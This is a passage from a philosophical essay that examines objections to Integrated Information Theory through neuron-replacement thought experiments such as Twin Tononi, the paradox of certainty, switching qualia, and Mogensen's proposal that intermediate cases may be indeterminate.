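Cerullo adds that IIT is especially vulnerable because one of its axioms is the unity of experience, and switching neurons on and off would let someone interrupt that unity at any point. However, the axiom applies to each experience at a given moment. It requires the woman's reduced experience to be a single whole, which it would be, but not to stay the same size over time.

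### Twin Tononi

Shanahan applies the objection to Tononi himself, imagining that he undergoes the operation with relays without knowing it. Afterwards, the man who remains, whom Shanahan calls Twin Tononi, behaves just like the original. He advocates IIT, rejects functionalism and insists that he is conscious.

Then somebody shows Twin Tononi a scan of his own head. His biological neurons are inactive, and a digital simulation produces everything he says and does. Shanahan gives him three options:

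- He can refuse to believe the scan.
- He can give up his claim to be conscious.
- He can give up his rejection of functionalism.

Shanahan sets the first option aside because the scan is accurate, and it would be to the twin's discredit to reject it no matter how much evidence he was shown. He thinks the second is very unlikely. Tononi and Koch write that their own consciousness is the one fact they are absolutely certain of, and whatever makes Tononi say so has a functional equivalent in the twin. So Twin Tononi will abandon his objection to functionalism. To keep their own objection, the real Tononi and Koch would have to say that the twin is a zombie whose most passionate protests are false.

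They can reasonably say that, because the twin's change of mind is weak evidence against IIT. He is functionally equivalent to Tononi, so he responds to the scan as Tononi would respond to a convincing fake. Suppose someone showed the real Tononi a faked scan while his neurons were working normally. If he trusted the scan and remained certain that he was conscious, he too would give up IIT, and nobody would conclude that IIT was false. The twin's rejection of IIT is no stronger evidence against it.

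Shanahan makes a better point about what justifies Tononi's certainty. If asked how he knows he is not a digital simulation, Tononi might answer that he is conscious and that IIT rules out conscious simulations. The twin would have given the same answer before he saw the scan. If we then ask each of them how he knows he is conscious, their answers will match again.

Shanahan argues that a person's claim to self-knowledge is legitimate only if their consciousness helps cause it. He describes a system that could meet this condition if IIT were true. The system is built from neurons, has high Φ, and can calculate Φ for any system. When it calculates its own Φ, it correctly reports that it is conscious. If engineers replaced its parts with digital equivalents, it would run the same calculation on a description of its new hardware and correctly report that it was not conscious. People, however,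 do not become certain that they are conscious by studying a scan and calculating Φ. Tononi and his twin both claim to be conscious through matching chains of cause and effect, and Shanahan holds that Φ plays no part in either chain.

Tononi and Boly's claims could support a reply. They hold that only what exists can cause and that only conscious entities genuinely exist, so we, not our neurons, cause our actions. On this view, Tononi's experience causes him to say that he is conscious. The twin's words have no such cause, because they come from a computer that has broken up into tiny complexes.

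This gives experience a causal role, but not the one Shanahan is asking for. A wooden lever can lift a stone, but a steel one would have lifted it just as well, so the fact that the lever is wooden doesn't explain the result. Tononi's experience might cause his words in the same way. If the experience had been missing but the function preserved, he would have said the same words. Because his words don't vary with the experience they describe, there is reason to doubt that they express knowledge of it.

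The better reply is to reject the demand for a causal link. On this view, having an experience is itself a person's evidence that she is conscious, and she needs no signal from it. Tononi has this evidence and his twin does not, although they say the same things. Anyone who thinks that experience is directly present to its subject can give this reply, and Tononi and Boly clearly think so, since they describe the existence of experience as immediate and irrefutable. The reply helps less with a half-replaced brain, whose owner has some experience directly present to her but still judges that she has much more.

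### Functionalism and self-knowledge

Shanahan concedes that functionalism shares this problem with IIT. A brain has no more access to its own functional organization than to its Φ, so a functionalist has to explain how a person can be certain of being conscious without looking inside her head. He concludes that no theory could bridge this gap if we insist on seeing it as a gap.

If experience depends on functional organization, however, any change that removed experience would also change how the brain processes information, and could therefore change what the person says. On IIT, if the surgeon preserves that organization, her reports would stay the same whether or not her experience faded.

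A functionalist who sets a fine-grained level of description faces a smaller version of the problem. Block's machine, which looks up every response in one enormous table, would also claim to be conscious, and most functionalists would say that it was not, just as IIT says that Twin Tononi is not. But functionalism seems to avoid a series of conscious, mistaken subjects leading up to the machine, unless tables of intermediate size raise the same problem.

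Shanahan's own reply is that "I am conscious" is not a claim. He compares it to a magician stepping out of a box and shouting "Ta da!" The magician is presenting himself, so it would make no sense to ask him for proof. Similarly, someone who says she is certain of being conscious is expressing her consciousness, not describing it. Shanahan thinks a theory of consciousness should explain when we ascribe consciousness to something, and that we should wait until we have interacted with human-level AI before deciding how to regard it.

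If he is right, Twin Tononi is not mistaken when he says that he is conscious, because he has not stated anything. But the proposal cannot remove Mary's error, because "These two reds look different to me" is a detailed description that can be true or false, and she keeps saying it after the difference has disappeared from her experience. Most of Joe's and Mary's errors are of this kind.

### The paradox of certainty

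Moon and Pae turn the possibility of error against the foundations of IIT. They call their argument the paradox of certainty, and it runs as follows:

1. If IIT is true, a person's judgements about her experience can come radically apart from her experience, even when she is fully alert.
2. If that can happen, it might be happening to us, so we cannot be certain that we are conscious.
3. IIT needs this certainty, since its first axiom is that experience exists, and Tononi paraphrases Descartes as "I experience therefore I am".
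4. So if IIT is true, we have no reason to suppose that it is true.

This does not show that IIT is false, because a theory can be true even if accepting it would take away our grounds for believing it. But IIT is presented as starting from something beyond doubt, so it is a problem if accepting the theory makes that starting point doubtful.

An IIT theorist can resist the second step by distinguishing Mary's mistake, which is about how much she experiences, from a mistake about whether one experiences anything. Moon and Pae infer that we might be making the second kind of mistake, like "deluded zombies". On IIT, however, a zombie has no thoughts, so it cannot be deluded. Anyone who really wonders whether she is conscious is conscious, because wondering is itself an experience. The possibility of Mary's case therefore does not undermine the first axiom, at least for a theorist who accepts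 that experience is its own evidence.

The theorist cannot reply that having neurons instead of relays protects us from this error. That would be a good answer to an empirical question, but Tononi and Koch say that everything apart from one's own consciousness is conjecture, including the existence of brains. IIT's certainty therefore can't depend on facts about neurons.

The other axioms are more vulnerable to the argument from error. According to Tononi and Boly, every experience exists for its subject and is specific, unitary, definite and structured, and anyone can verify this by introspection. The half-replaced woman would reach the same conclusion, and on IIT she would be right, since her reduced experience would still have all five properties. Her mistakes would concern what Tononi and Boly call accidental properties, such as whether there is any red. But her brain would have produced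 the same judgement about the axioms whatever her experience had been like. Tononi and Boly also argue that an experience without these properties is inconceivable, but the operation would not change her judgement about what is conceivable either.

The paradox therefore undermines the claim that all the axioms are irrefutable, but leaves them as plausible descriptions of experience that might be mistaken. IIT could continue on that basis. Its proponents already call the step from the axioms to the physical postulates an inference to a good explanation, and they would have to regard the axioms in the same way. The theory's credibility would then depend on its predictions, as with any other hypothesis.

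Moon and Pae propose a different repair, that an experience counts as conscious only if the subject could become aware of it. They think IIT's troubles come from neglecting metacognition, a system's ability to monitor its own states. In 2018 they wrote that a version of the theory with this requirement would deserve the name "IIT 4.0", but the version later given that name does not include it.

The proposal would not have solved the problem anyway. It rules out experiences that the subject could never recognize, such as a tepid pink that Joe is bound to mistake for bright red. But under IIT, the woman with relays is more likely to lose parts of her experience and keep the rest as vivid as before. She can recognize all the experience she still has, but she also believes she has experience that she lacks. A rule that every experience must be accessible does not exclude this mistake. Excluding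 it would require a rule that whenever a suitable system judges that it has an experience, it has one, which is close to the functionalism that IIT rejects.

### Facts and intuitions

Whether defenders of IIT can accept unnoticed fading depends on how much weight intuitions deserve. Tononi debated that question with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2014, over a different strange consequence of the theory. Aaronson objected that IIT implies a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than a human being if it were large enough. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted this and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, simple components that compare two on-off inputs, would be conscious. In the version of Φ they were discussing, the grid's Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with a hundred times as many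 gates would have about ten times the Φ.

Tononi replied that common sense once held that the sun orbits the Earth, and that a theory should be tested primarily against uncontroversial facts, "and not intuitions". These facts include that consciousness depends on the cortex and not the cerebellum, and that it vanishes in dreamless sleep. If IIT explains them, he argued, we should trust it about the grid.

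Aaronson answered that we need some intuitions to know what a theory of consciousness is about. If a new thermometer gives a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, we replace the thermometer, because part of what we mean by heat is that boiling water has more of it than ice. He calls such examples paradigm cases, and for consciousness they include that we are conscious, that most other people appear to be, and that rocks and walls are not. In unclear cases, such as fish, coma patients and hypothetical AIs, we might need a theory to find the answer.

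By this standard, unnoticed fading is easier to accept than the conscious grid. A brain that is half neurons and half radio relays is very far from a paradigm case, so a surprising verdict on it is not a good reason to reject a theory that gets the clear cases right. But the critics' intuition extends beyond that brain to a general principle that an attentive, rational subject has some knowledge of her own experience. Someone who regards that principle as part of the meaning of "experience" will reject IIT, as Aaronson rejects the faulty thermometer.

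Aaronson's best point is to ask how Tononi knows that the cerebellum is not conscious. It might have a rich experience of its own that "we" never hear about. If common sense can't rule out a conscious grid, it can't rule out a conscious cerebellum either, and then explaining why the cerebellum lacks experience doesn't count as a success for IIT.

Tononi and Koch rely on the observation that people who lose most of their cerebellum do not complain of any loss of consciousness. This still seems to be good evidence even if people can lose experience without noticing during gradual neuron replacement. When disease destroys the cerebellum, no computer supplies the missing signals, so if the cerebellum had been contributing to experience, the loss would probably have disturbed the patient's judgements too. Reports become worthless as evidence only when something artificial preserves the lost function.

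Tononi and Koch also offer a reason why reports should be reliable in natural brains, citing simulations in which simple artificial creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to find their way through mazes. The better adapted the creatures were, the higher their integrated information. If evolution tends to produce high Φ along with capable behaviour, then behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in animals but a bad one in computers. The simulations support a rough correlation in very simple creatures. They do not explain why a person's judgements should match her experience in detail, and IIT relies on detailed judgements. For example, part of Tononi's case for the conscious grid was that anyone who stares at a blank wall is immediately aware of countless places and the distances between them.

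Moon and Pae accuse IIT's proponents of a double standard, because they treat some intuitions as axioms and dismiss others as unscientific common sense. Moon and Pae consider IIT too immature to justify overruling intuitions the way established sciences do. When a reviewer suggested that the axioms are different because we have first-person access to them, they replied that introspection is too unreliable for this to help.

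That answer weakens their own case. If introspection is unreliable, Mary's errors are less absurd than they claim two pages later, when they find it hardly acceptable that a rational subject should make them. IIT's defenders have the opposite difficulty, because they need introspection to be reliable as the source of the axioms but unreliable in the hybrid brain. Their difficulty is easier to resolve. Introspection could work well in normal conditions and fail when someone tampers with its input, as happens in neuron replacement. The defenders only have to stop describing introspection as infallible.

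### An illusionist version of IIT

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen has proposed an illusionist version of IIT, which gives up more of the original theory. Illusionists think that the felt qualities of experience are a kind of illusion, and that a theory should explain why people are so sure they have them. For an illusionist, Mary's mistake is not special, since everyone is wrong to believe they have such qualities. The paradox of certainty also disappears, because the theory no longer starts from the indubitable existence of experience.

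It is then hard to see what Φ contributes to explaining neuron replacement. If the illusion is the judgement that one has vivid experiences, the outside computer fully preserves it, and the woman is as much under the illusion at the end of the operation as at the beginning. The illusion would depend on functional organization, as Chalmers says experience does. An illusionist could reply that the illusion is more than a judgement, perhaps a way in which a complex represents its own states, and that it weakens as the complex breaks up. But then the illusion would fade without the woman noticing, and the argument from error would apply to it instead of to experience.

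## Switching back and forth: memory, pain and choice

Critics of IIT have used Chalmers's switching case as well as his fading one. Their version of the switching case needs only a way to turn neurons off, a radio link and an ordinary computer.

### Neurons with a switch

In Cerullo's version, the nanobots leave the neurons alive and can turn them on and off. While a group of neurons is off, an outside computer does their work by radio, as in his version of fading qualia. He says that any theory that rejects computational functionalism must allow particular qualia to jump in and out of the subject's experience as control passes back and forth. In *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, Moon and Pae give Mary a prosthetic device that does the same job as the neurons behind her experience of red. They suppose that the device gives rise to blue, so flipping a switch from the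 neurons to the device makes a tomato look blue to her, and flipping it back makes it look red again. She doesn't notice either change. They argue that IIT has to allow this for the same reason it has to allow fading qualia.

IIT predicts a change for only some of these devices. As in gradual replacement, Mary's experience should stay the same if the device keeps the old wiring. If the device relays everything to an outside computer, she loses whatever contents depended on the replaced neurons. Her experience of the tomato's red would then disappear, with nothing replacing it, until someone flipped the switch back. Chalmers's switching argument also covers such cases of absent qualia.

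For red to turn into another colour, the device would have to be well integrated and yet have a different cause-effect structure. The coin counters in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* show that this is possible in a small system. Suppose an engineer installs counters 1 and 2 in one tollbooth with a switch between them. The counters use different patterns of on and off for the same count, so the switch has to set the counter taking over to that counter's pattern for the current count. The gate then opens on the eighth coin however often someone flips the switch. According to IIT, though, a flip after the first coin would change both how rich the experience is and what kind of experience it is. A device for Mary's brain would also have to preserve the dependencies among individual neurons, whereas neither counter preserves those among the other's units. IIT allows for such a device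 but gives no particular reason to expect that it would turn red into blue.

The meaning of "off" also matters, because IIT treats a silent neuron differently from one that cannot fire. If the surgeon kept the idle neurons quiet only by withholding their input, they could still form a complex among themselves and have an experience of their own. In Chalmers's arrangement, both circuits receive inputs all the time so that they stay in step. The disconnected neurons would therefore go on firing as usual, and under IIT some experience might continue in that tissue even though Mary no longer experienced red. To get the result that the critics describe, the switch has to make the idle neurons unable to respond at all.

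Mary's report stays the same whatever happens to her experience, because the living cells next to the relay receive the same signals at the same times as before.

Aides questions this in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*. If the brain is partly random, a circuit and its copy could drift into different states and produce slightly different outputs. Each output would seem normal by itself, but rapid switching between them might produce a pattern that neither circuit could produce alone. He compares this to a program with a random element that makes two slightly different abstract videos. Either video looks fine, but a video that alternates their frames may look wrong. He concedes that the visual noise people see with their eyes closed already looks somewhat like this, so they might not notice the switching.

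If Aides is right, Mary might notice a flicker, but that would not mean she had noticed the loss of red. Switching between two sets of living neurons with independent noise would produce the same flicker, although IIT predicts no loss of colour in that case. The surgeon could also remove the flicker by copying the state of one circuit into the other at each switch.

### A change of experience and an experience of change

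Chalmers concludes that the subject would overlook a huge change, which assumes that the change happens to someone. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance!* that he never justifies this assumption. In their version, a man called Bob has a silicon copy of his visual cortex as well as the original, and a switch determines which one is connected to the rest of his brain. They call the whole system CarboBob when the original cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees an apple as red, and SiliBob sees it as blue.

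When someone switches from the original cortex to the silicon one, the newly connected system has a different experience from the system connected a moment earlier. This is a change of experience, but SiliBob may not have an experience of change like the one a driver has when a traffic light turns green. Van Heuveln and colleagues accuse Chalmers of equivocating between the two.

They raise the possibility that Bob is two people only to show that the argument does not rule it out. They say that one can reasonably define an individual by physical make-up or by functional organization, but that either definition prejudges the dispute. They think we naturally see Bob as one person because we imagine the visual cortex delivering colours to an inner eye in the rest of the brain, which sees red and then blue. But there is no such viewer, because Bob cannot see colours without a visual cortex.

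Van Heuveln and colleagues then argue that SiliBob could not experience a change. To do so, he would have to compare the blue he sees now with a recollection of red. Chalmers holds that experiences are not physical states, so the brain cannot store them as experiences. It has to reconstruct them, and they say psychological evidence supports the view that recollection reuses some of the mechanisms of the original perception. In Bob's case those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, so SiliBob remembers the apple as blue and, as far as he can tell, it never changed colour.

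They also imagine a switch that destroys Bob's whole brain at each flip and instantly creates a copy in the other material. SiliBob would then be exactly as if CarboBob had never existed, so he could not access CarboBob's experiences. The same reasoning applies to the smaller switch. Any experience of change would have to correspond to some physical state of SiliBob, but his state after the flip is the same as if the silicon cortex had been connected all along. By contrast, if someone swaps the apple for a lime, the apple has left a trace in Bob's brain that does not match what he sees now.

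### Does the distinction help IIT?

Van Heuveln and colleagues make a good case that SiliBob would not experience a change, but Chalmers's argument does not require him to experience one. Chalmers's principle is that a rational, attentive person can notice a large change in his experience, and the flip violates it as long as Bob is one person throughout. Chalmers limited the size of each switch to keep the person the same, and replacing the whole brain exceeds that limit. Someone who thinks Bob would survive a new visual cortex, but perhaps not a new brain, can reject the comparison.

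IIT does not settle whether Bob is one person. It identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of a complex at a given moment, but does not specify what makes successive experiences belong to the same subject. If a theorist added that a subject lasts only as long as its complex contains the same units, people would cease to exist whenever the borders of their complex shifted. This can happen in ordinary life, and few people would accept that they cease to exist when it does.

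The point about recollection is more useful to IIT. While Mary is on the relay, the neurons that gave her the experience of red are outside her main complex, so her memories should lack red too. She would have no red past to compare with her colourless present, which helps to explain why she would not feel the loss. When the switch returns her to living neurons, she would wrongly remember having experienced red for the past minute, but nothing in her experience would conflict with the memory.

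However, van Heuveln and colleagues assume that the artificial system has experiences that differ from Bob's only in quality. Blue fits Bob's judgements as well as red does, so neither CarboBob nor SiliBob is wrong about his present experience. But Mary on the relay judges that she sees a vivid colour when she sees none, an error that does not depend on comparing one moment with another. Their objection therefore helps a causal-structure theorist with inverted qualia but not with absent qualia, which IIT predicts for the outside computer.

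The paper *Qualia* offers another way to defend unnoticed change. It sets aside the philosophical notion of qualia and argues that how things seem to a person, in the ordinary sense, can change without her noticing. An IIT theorist could use that claim but not the rest of the argument, because the paper also holds that a person's intrinsic properties do not determine how things seem to her, whereas IIT holds that experience is intrinsic to the complex.

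### Torturing the twin

Shanahan changes the example from colour to pain, using Twin Tononi, the computer-run counterpart of IIT's founder. This time the operation is reversible. Tononi's living neurons stay dormant in his head while the simulation runs. A switch stops the simulation and reactivates the neurons, updated with any changes in their digital counterparts, such as stronger or weaker synapses.

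The experimenters turn Tononi into his twin, torture the twin without telling him that he is a simulation, and then switch back to the living neurons. If IIT is right, the twin felt nothing while he screamed and begged for mercy. The restored Tononi will still complain about the torture, because he behaves exactly as he would have if his own neurons had been working all along.

The experimenters then tell him the truth. Shanahan doubts that Tononi would withdraw his complaints, but says he could consistently reply that his memories are deceiving him, that he must have felt nothing at the time, and that having such memories now is horrible enough. Shanahan finds it implausible that anyone would deny his own memory of torture to protect a theory, though he allows it for the sake of argument.

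The reply is stronger than Shanahan suggests. Under IIT too, recollection is an experience when a living brain produces it. If recollecting a pain means partly reconstructing it, as van Heuveln and colleagues propose for colour, Tononi's living neurons would now produce some of the suffering that the simulation did not, and the experimenters would have harmed him later than they appeared to.

The neurons must also be dormant. Suppose the experimenters kept them running in step with the simulation, as in Chalmers's arrangement, and disconnected only their outputs. Under IIT, Tononi would have felt all of the torture. He would not have noticed that he had lost control of his body, because the computer would have been making it do whatever he was trying to do.

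### Is a memory of pain evidence of pain?

A person who remembers that a broken arm hurt usually has good reason to believe that it did. But an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

odds of pain after remembering = odds of pain before × P(memory | pain) / P(memory | no pain)

Tononi will have the memory whether or not the simulation felt anything, because the procedure changes his synapses in the same way in both cases. The memory is therefore not evidence either way. If he thought beforehand that the simulation had a 5 percent chance of feeling pain, he should still think so afterwards, however vivid the memory is.

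A critic can ask why Tononi should then trust any memory of pain. As the previous section explained, an IIT theorist can say that having an experience is itself the evidence for it, but this covers only present experience. All that remains of yesterday's toothache is the memory, which would be the same if a computer had been standing in for the person's brain yesterday.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) make a broader complaint of this kind in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that on IIT and other causal-structure theories, experience has no causal power, so we cannot even trust people's reports of their own experience. Like Moon and Pae in the paradox of certainty, they conclude that accepting IIT undermines the theory's own foundations. Their argument extends to memory, since people usually report an experience after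 it is over.

An IIT theorist can answer that memory is reliable when a living brain forms it. The neural activity that underlies the pain also changes the synapses, so pain and memory occur together unless someone works hard to separate them. Similarly, a photograph is good evidence of a meeting even though a skilled forger could make an identical one, because we usually have no reason to suspect forgery.

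This seems to me a fair answer to the general doubt, but it has the awkward consequence that what a person can know about her past experience would depend on what was in her head at the time. Suppose a woman learned that a computer had been running her whole brain for the past year. She would have to conclude that she had felt nothing at her daughter's wedding that year, though she remembered crying with happiness. A functionalist would tell her that she had every reason to trust the memory.

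### The offer of $10,000

As an apology, the experimenters offer Tononi $10,000 to go through the procedure again. This time they will erase all memory of the torture from the digital brain before they switch back to living neurons. If IIT is true, the procedure would involve no pain and leave no painful memories, so Shanahan says an adherent should see it as easy money. He suggests that nobody would agree to it, however poor and dedicated to IIT they were.

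An adherent certain of the theory should accept if the experimenters leave no injuries. In Shanahan's story the twin bleeds, and those wounds would hurt once the neurons were active again. The adherent would also lose some hours of consciousness, as patients do under general anaesthetic. But he would have no reason to fear the torture itself, since Tononi and Koch hold that a computer simulating a brain would experience "next to nothing".

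He could never check whether he had been right. Some sedatives leave patients able to respond during a medical procedure but unable to remember it, so waking up without a memory of pain does not show that there was none. An adherent who took the offer a hundred times would be a million dollars richer and feel well, but he would have no more evidence than before about whether someone had been tortured a hundred times.

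### What a refusal would show

An adherent who refuses the offer may still believe IIT, because a small chance of real torture can outweigh the money. Suppose he would demand $10 million to undergo torture that he was sure to feel and then forget. He should accept the $10,000 only if he thinks the probability that the simulation feels pain is less than 1 in 1,000.

| Probability that the simulation feels pain | Expected cost | Should he accept $10,000? |
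|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000,000 | No |
| 1% | $100,000 | No |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | Indifferent |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | Yes |

The figures are only illustrative, but given them, someone could be 99 percent sure that the simulation feels nothing and still sensibly turn the money down. If no finite sum would persuade him to accept real torture, then any chance that the simulation feels pain is enough reason to refuse.

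The probability in the table can differ from the probability that IIT is false, because the simulation could feel nothing even if the theory is false, for instance if experience requires living tissue. Someone who gave IIT an 80 percent chance and divided the rest equally between functionalism and the living-tissue view would put the probability of pain at about 10 percent. They should also allow for the possibility that IIT is true but its proponents are wrong about large computers, since nobody can do the full calculation for one.

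A bet with lower stakes would reveal more about what he believes. Suppose he would want at least $1,000 to have a severe headache for an hour and then forget it, and the experimenters offer him $200 to let the simulation have the headache. He should refuse only if he thinks the chance that it feels pain is above 20 percent. A fairly confident adherent of the theory would accept, and a convinced functionalist would refuse. Shanahan's torture example is more vivid, but torture is so bad that people with very different beliefs would all refuse.

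An adherent might refuse for reasons other than doubt. He might be afraid anyway, as people hesitate to step onto a glass floor that they know will hold them. Anyone considering the offer will probably also picture the torture from the twin's point of view, and so imagine the pain that the theory says is absent. The adherent might also be sure that he would feel nothing himself, yet worry that the twin is a separate person who would suffer, which would give him a moral reason to refuse.

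Shanahan would still see a refusal as significant, because he holds that whether a theory of consciousness is acceptable depends only on how well it holds up in use, including in everyday life. People who will not act on a theory are not using it. But a refusal in the torture case is what we should expect from a cautious person who thinks IIT is probably right. Functionalists would face the same difficulty if someone offered them $10,000 to have a computer permanently take over from their neurons. If functionalism is true, they would lose nothing, but if IIT is true, they would in effect die. Many would probably refuse, and that would not refute functionalism.

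## Whether the intermediate cases could be indeterminate

The fading argument leaves an opponent of organizational invariance with two unattractive options. Either Joe's experience has faded without his noticing, or replacing one neuron ended it. Mogensen suggests a third option, that partway through the replacement it may be indeterminate whether Joe has any experience, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. If so, Joe never has a faded experience, and there is no particular neuron whose replacement ends his experience.

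Mogensen uses two assumptions to defend a biological theory on which experience requires living tissue. The first is that consciousness has vague boundaries, so some systems are borderline cases. The second, which he calls neural holism, is that the parts of a brain-wide pattern of activity carry experience only because they belong to such a pattern.

### How a vague word works

Suppose anyone with fewer than 10,000 hairs is clearly bald, anyone with more than 20,000 clearly is not, and our use of the word "bald" does not decide the cases in between. We could make the word precise by drawing a line anywhere between the two numbers, and no line would be more correct than another. Supervaluationism, one theory of vagueness, counts a sentence as true if it is true wherever we draw the line, false if it is false wherever we draw it, and otherwise neither. A man with 12,000 hairs is bald if the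 line is at 15,000 and not bald if it is at 11,000, so it is indeterminate whether he is bald.

Some supervaluationists add degrees of truth. About 80 percent of the acceptable lines lie above 12,000 hairs, so "he is bald" is true to a high degree, and the degree rises steadily as he loses hair. No single hair marks the change, because for any given hair, "he became bald when he lost this one" is true on only one of the many acceptable lines and so is not true.

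In Mogensen's own example, admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace tiny pieces of it with gold, keeping its shape, until no bronze is left. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal. The example also matters for Joe because at every stage it is determinate that no bronze of any other philosopher stands there.

### From the statue to Joe

The argument applies the same reasoning to Joe's brain:

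1. Dave's vivid experience of the basketball game is a particular pattern of activity across his whole brain. Any clearly different experience would be a clearly different brain-wide pattern.
2. Replacing neurons with chips does not change the pattern, because each chip does what its neuron did. So if Joe has any such pattern of brain activity, it is Dave's.
3. "Brain activity" is a vague term. Once chips make up a large enough share of the system, it is indeterminate whether its activity counts as the activity of a brain.
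4. So it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's experience, and determinate that he has no other.
5. Joe therefore does not have a faded experience. Nor is there any neuron of which it is true that Dave's experience was present before the surgeon replaced it and absent afterwards.

Joe still exclaims about the bright uniforms, but he no longer counts against Chalmers's principle that conscious, rational subjects can judge their own experience accurately. If we draw the line so that Joe has a brain, he has exactly Dave's experience and describes it correctly. If we draw it so that he doesn't, he is not conscious, so the principle doesn't apply to him.

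Mogensen's published article adds a reply that was not in his working paper. Joe may falsely claim to be definitely conscious, but Robot makes the same false claim, and anyone who denies organizational invariance has already accepted that. Chalmers also presents his principle as a regularity that we observe, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial borderline case to which it might extend.

Chalmers could ask where definite experience ends and indeterminate experience begins. If replacing a single neuron crossed that border, there would still be a sudden change, though a milder one. The usual answer is that "definitely" is also vague, so this border is no sharper than the one between having experience and lacking it. People who doubt that answer for baldness, a standard example of vagueness, will not find it more convincing for experience.

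### Replacing the visual neurons first

Neural holism matters if the surgeon first replaces every neuron that encodes visual information and no others. It seems natural to say that Joe still hears the crowd and feels his headache, since the neurons for hearing and pain are untouched, but that he definitely sees nothing. He would then be conscious and would insist that he could see, so Chalmers's argument would work again.

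Mogensen has to deny that Joe is in this state. According to neural holism, the neurons that encode the crowd's noise contribute to an experience of sound only as part of a pattern that binds information from across the brain. In Joe, that pattern runs through both neurons and chips. He has all of Dave's experience, including the visual part, if the pattern counts as brain activity, and none of it if it doesn't. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether Joe hears anything.

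This does not imply that people who go blind after damage to the visual cortex lose their other experiences, because their remaining neurons still form a brain-wide pattern that lacks only visual information. The contrast with Joe is uncomfortable, though, because a man whose visual cortex was destroyed would definitely still feel his headache, while replacing it with chips that worked perfectly might make it indeterminate whether he felt anything.

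Mogensen derives neural holism from phenomenal holism, the view that the parts of someone's total experience are conscious only because the whole is. This view would explain why everything a person experiences at one moment belongs to a single overall experience. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism with some caveats, so he is not well placed to object.

Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the best-known alternative, causes a different problem for Chalmers. It holds that local activity at the back of the brain can produce a visual experience by itself, which counts against holism. But such activity need not be available for report, so introspection could miss an experience even in a healthy brain. Mogensen concludes that someone who rejects holism for this reason also has reason to doubt Chalmers's principle about introspection. He allows that there may be other reasons to reject holism that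 would not undermine the fading argument.

Mogensen seems to have become more comfortable with holism over time. In the March 2024 working paper, he called his reliance on it the "greatest weakness" of the response and said he went back and forth on whether he believed it. In the 2025 article, he describes both assumptions as plausible but controversial, and drops the working paper's conclusion that we should be less confident that conscious AI systems can be built.

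### Can experience be borderline?

The most serious objection is that experience seems to have no borderline cases. A person who barely smells smoke is definitely having an experience, so a faint smell is not a borderline case. A borderline case would have to lie between the faintest experience and none at all, and it is hard to see what could be there. Philosophers who share this intuition include Searle, Michael Tye, Colin McGinn and Chalmers.

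Mogensen replies that few of them have argued for it explicitly, and that the arguments they have given face serious difficulties. He also appeals to evolution. Living things changed gradually over billions of years, from single cells to human beings, and it is hard to believe that the first conscious animal had a parent that definitely experienced nothing. He thinks that rejecting borderline cases leaves only extreme options, such as holding that everything is conscious or that nothing is.

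He also says that the objection comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks that experience is a kind of brain activity already has reason to expect borderline cases of experience. This shows that the biological theory is consistent, but an opponent can argue that since brain activity has borderline cases and experience doesn't, experience is not brain activity.

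That opponent would be relying heavily on an intuition that there is reason to distrust here. When we try to imagine a borderline case, we ask what it would be like, which already assumes that it would definitely be like something, so we would fail to imagine one whether or not such cases were possible. The intuition that Joe could not be badly wrong about a vivid red does not have this problem. Mogensen's position is controversial, but it replaces a consequence that most people find bizarre with one that is mainly hard to imagine.

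### If there is a sharp line after all

Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. On their view, losing some particular hair makes a man bald, and replacing some particular neuron would end Dave's experience. Mogensen argues that even such a sharp cutoff would be acceptable.

He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The writing gets fainter, but every sentence still describes bright yellow socks. Similarly, the physical state that carries an experience might deteriorate while what the experience represents stays vivid, until the experience disappears in one step.

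Mogensen thinks it is unsurprising that Joe would not notice the deterioration. When we attend to our experience of a blue sky, we mostly end up attending to the blue of the sky, so a change in the experience that left the represented blue the same would be very difficult to detect. This version also answers the objection that experience cannot be borderline, because on epistemicism there could always be a fact about whether Joe was conscious.

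Another defence of sudden loss uses a mathematical model. Mogensen reports that Sebastián and Martínez (2024) describe the vividness of experience, H, with the equation

dH/dt = L × H + H³ − H⁵

where L depends on the number of active neurons. At L = 0 vividness can settle at 1. As L falls to −0.25, this resting value falls only to about 0.71, but below −0.25 the only resting value is 0, so vividness collapses. A smooth law can therefore turn a tiny loss of neurons into a total loss of experience. Mogensen objects that nothing suggests that vividness follows this equation, and that H still passes through every value on its way to zero. During the collapse, then, Joe would briefly have a faint experience that he judged to be vivid, which is what the model was supposed to avoid.

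### Definite experience in integrated information theory

IIT's axiom that every experience is definite does not by itself conflict with Mogensen's proposal. He could agree that any experience Joe has is definite, since it would be exactly like Dave's, and still say that it is indeterminate whether Joe has that experience.

The conflict comes from the rule for complexes, which compares exact φs values and so always gives a yes-or-no answer. A complex may have a very poor experience, but it definitely has one. IIT also avoids the puzzle about the first conscious animal, but in doing so it attributes minimal experiences to extremely simple systems.

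The vagueness of "brain activity" does not make the intermediate cases indeterminate either, because IIT does not depend on what the units are made of. The term "unit" is not vague in the theory, because φs also determines how large the units are.

Even if an IIT theorist found a vague term in the theory, IIT would still conflict with neural holism. IIT also implies that a part of a complex has no experience of its own while it remains a part. But when relays replace some of the neurons, the remaining ones can form a smaller complex. The woman looking at the tomato would then definitely have an experience, and it would definitely differ from her original one. The analogy with the statue fails because, on IIT, a different complex would take the place of the original.

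### When Φ had no single value

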